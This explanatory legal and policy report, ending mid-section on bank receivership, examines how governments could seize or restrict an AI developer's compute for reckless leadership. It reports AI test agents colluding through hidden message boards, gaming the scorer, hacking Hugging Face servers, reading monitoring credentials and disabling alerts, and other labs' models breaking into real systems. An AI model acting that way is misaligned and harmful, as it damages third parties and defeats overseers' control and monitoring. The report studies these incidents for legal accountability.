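# Confiscating an AI developer's computing power for reckless leadership: legal tools, thresholds and objections

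## What computing power is, who holds it, and the ways it can be taken away

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training these models and running them for customers takes compute, which consists of very large numbers of specialised chips and the data centres that house and power them. A government confiscates compute when it takes ownership or control of that equipment from the developer. One reason to do so would be that the company's leaders were reckless, meaning they knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. Several legal tools could have this effect. They differ in what they take and, because most developers do not own the machines they use, in whom they take it from.

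A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense and adjusts them repeatedly as the model works through text, images or other data. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, which engineers count in operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). Running the finished model takes a little more arithmetic for each answer, which adds up to a great deal across hundreds of millions of users.

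AI models have reliably improved as developers trained them with more computing power, or compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months and had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. They pointed to scaling laws, the finding that a model's error on its training task falls along a power law as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore reduces the error by about the same proportion, so each further improvement of that size takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

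Developers have kept paying for more computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later. OpenAI's power capacity rose over the same period from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. About half of its 2025 compute went to research and training, and the rest served users. A government that confiscated all of it would therefore stop a service with around a billion users as well as the research.

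### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Besides compute, a developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people, all of which are hard for a regulator to control. Anyone online can copy a published algorithm, and removing the original leaves the copies in place. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. People can resign or emigrate, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to stop them. Chips, by contrast, are physical goods, and capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to anyone else.

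Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, because a large cluster of chips fills an industrial building and draws tens of megawatts or more. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging a cable. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. It also comes from few suppliers. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI work. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML could make.

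The nineteen authors, five of them then at OpenAI, concluded from this that control of compute can strengthen the enforcement of rules against "reckless or malicious development or use". Their example of recklessness is development that violates established safety requirements. That test is looser than conscious disregard of a risk, since a company can break a safety rule by accident. A regulator could cut the supply of chips to a company that seemed likely to break the rules, or to one that had already broken them, as a penalty. It could also make large-scale cloud access conditional on, say, an audit, and withdraw access if a violation came to light. The authors offered these as sketches and said that they "vary significantly in their views" of which would be desirable.

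They also acknowledged that cutting off compute is a "blunt instrument" and that central control over it invites abuse by officials and lobbying by powerful companies. Some capable models need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and a dangerous biological model might need no more. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given ability each year. They would therefore reserve compute controls for harms too large for any company to pay for afterwards, and would add safeguards such as judicial review.

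Some of these limits have since tightened. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents. A fully decentralised network of this kind has no single site for a regulator to switch off. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that developers can make a model more capable by using more compute while it answers, which a rule based on training compute would miss.

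Both developments weaken numerical thresholds more than they weaken confiscation. An order against a named company needs no threshold, and each of the three largest users of compute had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. Ansari acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether dispersed training can keep up with the frontier. Copying is a bigger problem for confiscation. Training takes a huge cluster, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a finished model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips, and nobody can recall weights that a company has published. If a government seizes the machines after training has ended, others may still be able to run the dangerous model elsewhere.

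### Who holds the machines

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

A few developers do own their machines, or belong to a parent company that does. The clearest case is Google DeepMind, whose parent held more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, mainly because of chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI. Elon Musk's lab xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, is the only frontier developer listed as an owner in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). At companies like these, the same leadership would have to answer an order against the developer and an order against the owner.

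Others rent from a compute provider. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take the entire capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported. SpaceX's own lab carried on at a separate site. Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel on 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), from the investor newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, the arrangement has since grown to two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and SpaceX may give notice on the earlier one from January 2027.

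Musk also wrote on X that his company could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI did things that hurt humanity. Fortune (2026) reported the post and noted that the formal press release contained no such clause. If the right exists, a company that leases out computing power can take it back under a contract, while a government would need a statute to do the same.

In the remaining arrangement, a partner finances and builds a site for the developer's use. Anthropic began signing such deals around September 2026 under the name Anthropic Direct, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres. Anthropic leases the compute for five years, for a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest. Broadcom, a chip designer, may provide up to $42 billion of financing.

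When chips are bought with borrowed money, the developer using them may have little ownership stake in them. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a separate financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Lenders and Broadcom would therefore bear the loss of those chips before Anthropic's shareholders did. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, compared with the $482 million it spent on property and equipment in the preceding six months, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

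In all these ownership figures, Epoch AI attributes chips to owners informally, without strict legal criteria. That is good enough for counting chips, but a court would want the title documents, which may name a company that few people have heard of.

### Seven ways of taking compute away

The word "confiscation" can refer to several acts that lawyers distinguish. In a seizure, officials take physical or legal custody of property, for instance by sealing a data hall, without deciding who owns it. Forfeiture permanently transfers ownership to the state, without payment, because of the property's link to an offence. In a taking, the government acquires property for public use, and the US Constitution requires it to pay the owner.

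A shutdown order requires someone to stop training or running a model but leaves the equipment in place. The AI Kill Switch Act, a current bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or otherwise limit its model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call (2026) reported the week after an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment. In Britain, *Alex Sobel's amendment*, as posted by the campaign group ControlAI, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or only of the AI systems in them. Closing a whole data centre affects its owner and every customer using it, most of whom may have nothing to do with the emergency.

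A government can limit how much compute a developer uses, or for what purposes, without cutting off access entirely. The Lieu–Moran bill would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a system, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

A government can also deny the developer future chips or cloud service without taking the machines it already has. Ansari rates export controls and cloud access control as deployable today, whereas off-switches built into the chips still need research. Export controls can also apply to more than hardware. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models.

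Dissolution ends the company's legal existence. Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would subject companies that develop superintelligent AI to a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also create an agency to supervise the destruction of any such system.

The table gives the ordinary case for each measure. A particular statute or court order could change any entry.

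| Measure | Who owns the machines afterwards | Who controls them | Does the owner get paid? | Can the government undo it? | What happens to the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | The same owner, for the time being | The government | Normally no | Yes, by returning them | Officials hold only the copies on the seized machines |
| Forfeiture | The state | The state | No | Rarely, once the judgment is final | Copies elsewhere stay out of reach unless the order names them |
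| Compensated taking | The state | The state | Yes | Only by selling or giving the machines back | The developer keeps its other copies unless the government takes those too |
| Shutdown order | The same owner | The same holder, minus the forbidden use | Normally no | Yes, by lifting the order | The developer keeps them |
| Limits on use | The same owner | The same holder, within the limit | Normally no | Yes | The developer keeps them |
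| Denial of future chips or cloud service | The same owner | The same holder, until current contracts end | No | Yes, though the developer cannot recover lost time | The developer keeps them |
| Dissolution | Creditors or buyers, for machines the developer owned; the provider, for rented ones | A liquidator, then the new holder | Only from what remains after debts | Hardly ever | They pass on with the other assets unless a court orders custody or destruction |

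None of the seven ways automatically secures the model's weights. Companies keep backups, and some copies run on a cloud partner's machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may lack operational control over such machines. An order meant to contain a model would have to name the weights and cover everyone who holds them.

### A developer that rents 100,000 chips

Suppose that a developer owns no machines and rents 100,000 H100s from a provider. Going by the figures for Colossus 1, the site would need roughly 140 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues credit an H100 with 990 trillion operations a second at its peak, and assume that a training run achieves 30% of that:

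100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

This cluster could repeat GPT-4's training, estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, in about eight days. OpenAI had about as much compute in total at the end of 2023. Two years later, the cluster would have been 6% of OpenAI's fleet.

The provider owns the chips and the building, and probably owes a bank money for them. The developer has a rental contract, some money, and the weights of its model, which it stores on the provider's drives and backs up elsewhere.

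If marshals seize the machines, the provider loses possession of its property even though nobody has accused it of wrongdoing. The developer loses the service and any unfinished training run stored on the drives. The backup of the model survives, and a few dozen chips rented from another company would be enough to run one copy again.

Forfeiture makes the mismatch worse, because the blameless provider loses its chips to the state while the company whose leaders caused the trouble loses a rental contract. To hurt the developer through forfeiture, the government would have to take the developer's own money, contract rights and model weights.

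If the government takes the chips and pays the provider for them, it remedies the injustice to the provider. But the developer might then claim compensation for the rest of its lease, and the public could end up paying the reckless party. The government might instead take over only the developer's lease until it expires. The provider would then keep its chips and continue to collect rent.

Neither company gives up any property under a shutdown order. If the order names the developer, the model stops and the developer probably still owes rent on idle chips. If it names the provider, the provider must cut off a paying customer, and the two may go to court over who bears the loss.

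Limits on use can leave the developer with only part of the cluster. Suppose a court lets it keep 20,000 chips to serve existing customers and forbids all training. The provider could rent the other 80,000 to somebody else if the contract allows it. The provider could also get some idea of whether the developer was complying from its internet traffic, without reading its data. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) explains that machines that serve users need constant internet traffic, while training clusters mostly read data stored on site.

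Denying a developer future chips and service has no immediate effect, because all 100,000 of its chips keep working until the contract lapses. The harm comes as rivals grow and the developer does not. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025. If an equally large rival grew at that pace, a developer stuck at 100,000 chips would have a quarter of the rival's compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. But the ban would have to bind every provider. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier models, so a determined developer could seek capacity elsewhere.

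When a court dissolves a developer that leases its chips, the provider loses a customer but keeps all the chips. The developer's money, contracts and weights go to a liquidator, who ordinarily sells what it can and pays the creditors. A buyer could acquire the weights, sign a new lease with the same provider and have the same model running on the same 100,000 chips within weeks. The model would have different people in charge of it, which might be all the court wanted, but little would have changed if the danger was the model itself.

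## When a developer's leadership counts as reckless

To act against a company because of its leaders, a government has to show that those leaders were at fault. American law grades fault mainly by how much a person knew about the risk. It also has rules for deciding when a person's knowledge counts as the company's. The best-documented case to apply these rules to is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task by itself, for example by writing and running code.

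### Degrees of fault

People are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would, whether or not they noticed the risk. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a developer could seal off a test network for $1 million. Without the seal there is a 5% chance that agents escape and do $100 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so a developer that saves the $1 million is negligent even if nobody there thought about the danger.

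Gross negligence is a more serious failure than ordinary negligence. The California Supreme Court described it in City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court (2007) as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. Like ordinary negligence, it does not require awareness of the risk.

Recklessness usually means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This definition comes from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that many American states have drawn on since 1962. The Code also requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation. A prosecutor therefore has to prove that the risk was large, that the defendant knew about it, and that the defendant had no good enough reason to take it. A surgeon who tries a dangerous operation on a dying patient knows the risk is large but has a good reason to take it.

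Knowledge is the next level of fault above recklessness. Under the Code, a person knowingly causes a result if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it. Courts usually treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge too. In Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), the US Supreme Court said that deliberate ignorance requires believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who suspects that agents are escaping and tells staff to stop reporting escapes would probably meet that test.

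A manager might approve a hacking test on a network that turns out to have a route to the internet. The manager is negligent if a reasonable manager would have looked for the route, and grossly negligent if nobody looked. The manager is reckless if an engineer had reported the route and the manager went ahead anyway to meet a deadline. If agents had escaped by the same route in each of the last ten tests and the manager launched the eleventh without changes, a jury could find that the manager acted knowingly.

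Civil courts often accept a weaker version of recklessness. The Supreme Court noted in Farmer v. Brennan (1994) that civil law generally covers a risk that is "either known or so obvious that it should be known". Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, a person is reckless if they knew of the danger, or knew facts that would make it obvious to others in their position, and if the precaution was so small a burden compared with the risk that skipping it shows indifference. A chief executive who never considered that agents might escape could be reckless by this standard but not under the Model Penal Code. A law that made recklessness a ground for confiscation would have to specify which standard applies.

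### How a company comes to know something

Federal courts usually hold a company responsible for what its employees do and know in the course of their jobs, if they act at least partly for its benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this rule for crimes in New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States (1909). The employee can be junior. If one researcher saw AI agents escaping and consciously let the test continue, the company could be reckless even if nobody senior knew.

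Often no single employee knows all the relevant facts. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank was legally required to report such withdrawals and failed to do so 31 times. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the employees knew, so that if one understood one part of the reporting rule and a colleague understood another, the bank understood both. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies should not escape liability because they divide knowledge among employees along with the work.

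Pooling employees' knowledge works better for proving what a company knew than for proving its attitude. If two employees each know a harmless-looking fact, it doesn't follow that either of them saw a danger and ignored it. In the bank's case, the jury also had to find that the bank broke the law wilfully, which jurors could infer from flagrant indifference to the reporting duty. In United States v. Science Applications International Corporation (2010), another federal appeals court went further and refused to let the government prove a contractor's fraudulent state of mind by pooling what its employees knew.

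The law can also hold officers responsible because of their position. In United States v. Park (1975), inspectors found signs of rodents in a warehouse of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. They had already written to its president, John Park, about similar conditions in another warehouse. The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction and $250 fine because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not do so. The government did not have to prove what he was thinking, although an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. This rule applies to offences that require no guilty state of mind, such as shipping contaminated food, so a conviction under it would not prove that an AI executive was reckless.

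Two other rules better fit a case about reckless leadership. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated them. California has a similar rule for punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. When an employee causes the harm, the company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent knew of the danger in advance and consciously disregarded it, or authorised or approved the wrong.

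Directors can also be at fault for never setting up a way to hear bad news. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for managers to report on it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

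The fullest independent account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI analysing more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They relied heavily on AI agents to read this material and warned that those agents were often unreliable.

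OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because the test had mistakes. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but all of them could install software from a shared store called Artifactory. Agents noticed traces of one another there and began leaving messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board.

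Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate valid flags without doing the tasks. They also expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, although OpenAI had not included such a check. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. One found login credentials exposed online. Agents also uploaded a dataset containing malicious code, which eventually let them run commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 joined the attack. METR found that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, and went ahead because it might help the group.

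According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including the credentials for a monitoring tool. The dates below come mainly from METR and from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

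| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents are using unsanctioned message boards during training |
| 26 June | A model gains administrator access to Artifactory, for the first time according to OpenAI |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI launches the ExploitGym runs, and agents set up the main message board |
| 10 July | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials to the board |
| 11 July | Agents gain control of Hugging Face servers |
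| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI system of unknown origin has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer and soon learns that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

### What OpenAI's managers knew

OpenAI apparently did not realise during the attack that its own agents were carrying it out. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) uses OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference to show that it found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

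OpenAI's managers could have been reckless without knowing about this particular attack, because recklessness concerns awareness of a risk. They would have been reckless if they knew agents were likely to escape and do serious harm, and carried on without a good reason.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that models were breaking out of their testing environments. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", The Next Web reported. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. According to CyberScoop, the model that did most of the damage was trained by OpenAI to be "highly persistent" and used by only a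 small number of its staff.

It is much less clear who received the warnings. Some staff apparently knew about a message board and did not tell the executives responsible for security incidents. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and response, so METR made no finding about managers. OpenAI's own report contains almost nothing about what its employees were thinking, as a critic complained in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. Emails, meeting notes and testimony could provide this information, but outsiders have seen little such material.

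The case for negligence is strong on the public record. A group of state attorneys general wrote in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI relied on its test environment being isolated without confirming that it was. A reasonable developer would have checked before asking powerful models to hack. The case for gross negligence is weaker, since OpenAI did have a restricted environment and some monitoring.

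Combining what individual employees knew would help show that the company knew of the risk. Between them, employees may have known that agents were communicating, that a model had gained administrator rights, and that this model was unusually persistent. But their combined knowledge would not show that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or any other senior leader put those facts together and decided to continue.

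The cost of precautions also matters, particularly under the civil test. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now restrict network access during tests and alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. If OpenAI could make these changes so quickly, they were probably affordable beforehand. A court might never hear that argument, however, because California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, so that people are not afraid to fix things. California would then need other evidence that the precautions were affordable, such as internal proposals from before July.

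Ignorance became a much weaker defence after 17 July, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents could escape, cooperate and attack a real company. Four days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review, so senior people knew of the matter. If managers then ran similar tests without adequate changes, a prosecutor could far more easily show that they knew of the risk. In their letter, the states demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely.

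Alabama then issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe had broken consumer law, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A company that cannot control its models may be only negligent if it does not realise this, but it is closer to reckless if it does and continues anyway.

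### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, the company OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unnamed parties. It does not name Altman or any other executive as a defendant. The claims below are the state's allegations, and it still has to prove those that OpenAI disputes.

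Bonta's central allegation is that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases, but Bonta says it deliberately omits or removes them during experiments. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. That wording lets California argue either negligence, for missing the signs, or recklessness, for ignoring them.

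The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy for managing severe risks, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A broken internal rule can be useful evidence of awareness, since somebody at the company must have recognised the danger to write the rule. It is weaker evidence about a particular manager, who may not have known that staff were ignoring the rule.

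Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth and speed ahead of safety. In a newsletter the following Sunday, he wrote that the company "disregarded red flags", according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*. That phrase describes recklessness, although neither of his legal claims depends on it.

California further alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing ("at least 80" in Bonta's press release). The state describes some serious incidents, including attacks on databases of widely used code and on foreign government databases holding health information. Without dates and details, however, the total is weak evidence about the leadership. Careful testing could produce 80 minor escapes that engineers caught and fixed, but it would be very damaging if the escapes continued after executives had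 received reports of the first few.

Some of the alleged conduct came after the attack. According to Headwaters Wire, the state says that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

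The suit's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta says that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably endangers the public.

Neither an Unfair Competition Law claim nor a nuisance claim requires proof of recklessness. Businesses can violate the Unfair Competition Law without intending to. A nuisance claim depends mainly on the danger, though California courts have considered whether a manufacturer knew about the hazard when it promoted a product. Attorney General Rob Bonta could therefore win without any judge deciding what OpenAI's leaders knew. If a future law allowed confiscation for reckless leadership, such a win would not by itself establish that the leadership was reckless.

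The state wants a court order (an injunction) to change OpenAI's practices and another to end the alleged nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) says the state is also seeking damages, but the complaint's title lists only penalties and court orders.

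OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. That claim of cooperation conflicts with Bonta's account of the subpoenas, and a judge could settle the dispute by comparing what Bonta requested with what OpenAI sent.

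### Reckless models and reckless managers

People also use the word "reckless" for the models themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

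This judgment is about the models' behaviour and does not show that any manager at Anthropic knew about the faulty connection. On these facts, the human error looks more like negligence than recklessness. Conversely, managers who release a hacking agent onto a network they know is open are reckless even if the agent behaves perfectly.

The distinction matters legally because the rule about employees is so broad. If an agent counted as an employee, the law might treat OpenAI as having knowingly attacked Hugging Face, since METR found that OpenAI's agents recognised that what they were doing was wrong. But the established rules attribute people's knowledge to a company, and an AI agent is not legally a person. A court would more naturally treat the agent as a dangerous tool and ask how carefully people had handled it.

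Politicians of both parties have held people responsible rather than AI systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the incident was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). Bonta likewise said "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

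Bessent was making a political statement about who should be held responsible for the attack, and he said in the same interview that the government would not relieve AI companies of liability. He did not claim that OpenAI's managers were aware of the risk. His view is compatible with negligence, or even with a rule like the one in Park, which holds managers responsible for what they had the power to prevent.

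Reports about reckless models still matter for judging managers later. Once a developer has written that its models ignore signs that they are attacking real systems, its leaders can hardly claim ignorance if it happens again. This gives companies a reason not to investigate their failures thoroughly, because doing so produces evidence against them. METR acknowledged that its own work might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and said that this concern had affected some of its drafting decisions. A legal standard that punished companies only for risks they knew about would make the problem worse. The civil standard of recklessness helps somewhat, because a company cannot avoid liability by overlooking an obvious risk.

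### Whether other developers' incidents are an excuse

OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar problems. Besides the four cases at Anthropic, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a break-in (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies (*After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

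The classic case on this kind of defence is The T.J. Hooper (1932), which also came before Judge Hand. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio weather forecasts would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. The owners could point out that few tug companies supplied receivers. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available device and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

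A court can treat the AI industry's habits as evidence of reasonable care without being bound by them. Checking that a hacking test has no route to the internet is a good candidate for a mandatory precaution, because it costs much less than the damage it prevents and does not depend on any unsolved problem in AI research. Getting models to stop by themselves when they detect that a target is real is harder, and a developer could fairly say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee it.

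The T.J. Hooper is about negligence, however, and the comparison with other companies helps OpenAI more against a charge of recklessness. To prove recklessness under the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor must show a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. If several competent companies make much the same mistake at about the same time, it is harder to call any one company's mistake a gross deviation. OpenAI could add that it had fewer warnings from elsewhere, because most of the other cases became public after its own.

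The cases are only partly similar. Anthropic described a misconfiguration and models that wrongly treated their targets as simulated. At OpenAI, about 700 agents coordinated an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days, and some of them had been using secret message boards since May. That earlier period counts against OpenAI because its length gave managers more chances to notice.

When incidents are common, the next one is also easier to foresee. A developer that had read about the break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google by the end of September 2026 would know that agents escape from tests and attack real companies. If it then ran a hacking test without checking the network, it would have little defence. The same evidence makes it harder to justify taking computing power from one developer and letting a rival rent it, unless the rival can show that its tests are better contained.

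## How banks, mines and nuclear plants are stopped for bad management

American regulators have been stopping badly run banks, mines and nuclear plants for decades. Some of their powers require proof that managers behaved badly, while others require proof that serious harm is likely, whoever is to blame. Confiscating an AI developer's computing power for reckless leadership would require proof of bad conduct. In these older industries, regulators usually respond to bad conduct by removing the manager or halting the work, and the owner keeps the equipment.

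### Banks

A federal bank regulator can remove a director or officer under 12 U.S.C. 1818(e) if it proves misconduct, a harmful effect and culpability. The misconduct can be breaking a law, engaging in an unsafe practice or breaching a duty to the bank. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, explains the other two elements in its manual *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions*. The misconduct must have caused or threatened a loss to the bank, put depositors' interests at risk, or enriched the person. The person must also have been dishonest or shown "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness.

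In Grubb v. FDIC (1994), a federal appeals court described wilful disregard as deliberately exposing a bank to an abnormal risk of loss, and continuing disregard as heedless indifference to the consequences over a period of time. Continuing disregard is close to recklessness in civil law. A regulator can prove it from a long record of ignored warnings, without an email in which the banker admits knowing the risk.

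A banker facing removal normally gets a hearing 30 to 60 days after the regulator gives notice. If the bank or its depositors need protection sooner, the regulator can suspend the banker immediately, and the banker has ten days to ask a federal court to lift the suspension. After a removal, the bank stays open under someone else, and the removed banker cannot work at any insured bank without official consent.

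Regulators narrowed this power in 2026. For decades they had punished "unsafe or unsound" practices without a binding definition of the term, according to the law firm note *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (Crowell, 2026). Under a rule that took effect on 2 November, a practice counts only if it departs from accepted standards of prudence and either has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or puts the insurance fund at material risk, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (Orrick, 2026). OCC and FDIC (2026) said the change prioritizes material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. An AI rule on this model would cover a test network likely to let agents escape, but not missing paperwork.

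Receivership goes much further than removal. The FDIC takes over the entire bank, including the powers of its directors and shareholders, and sells it or winds it up. The main trigger is a ratio:

tangible equity ÷ total assets ≤ 2%

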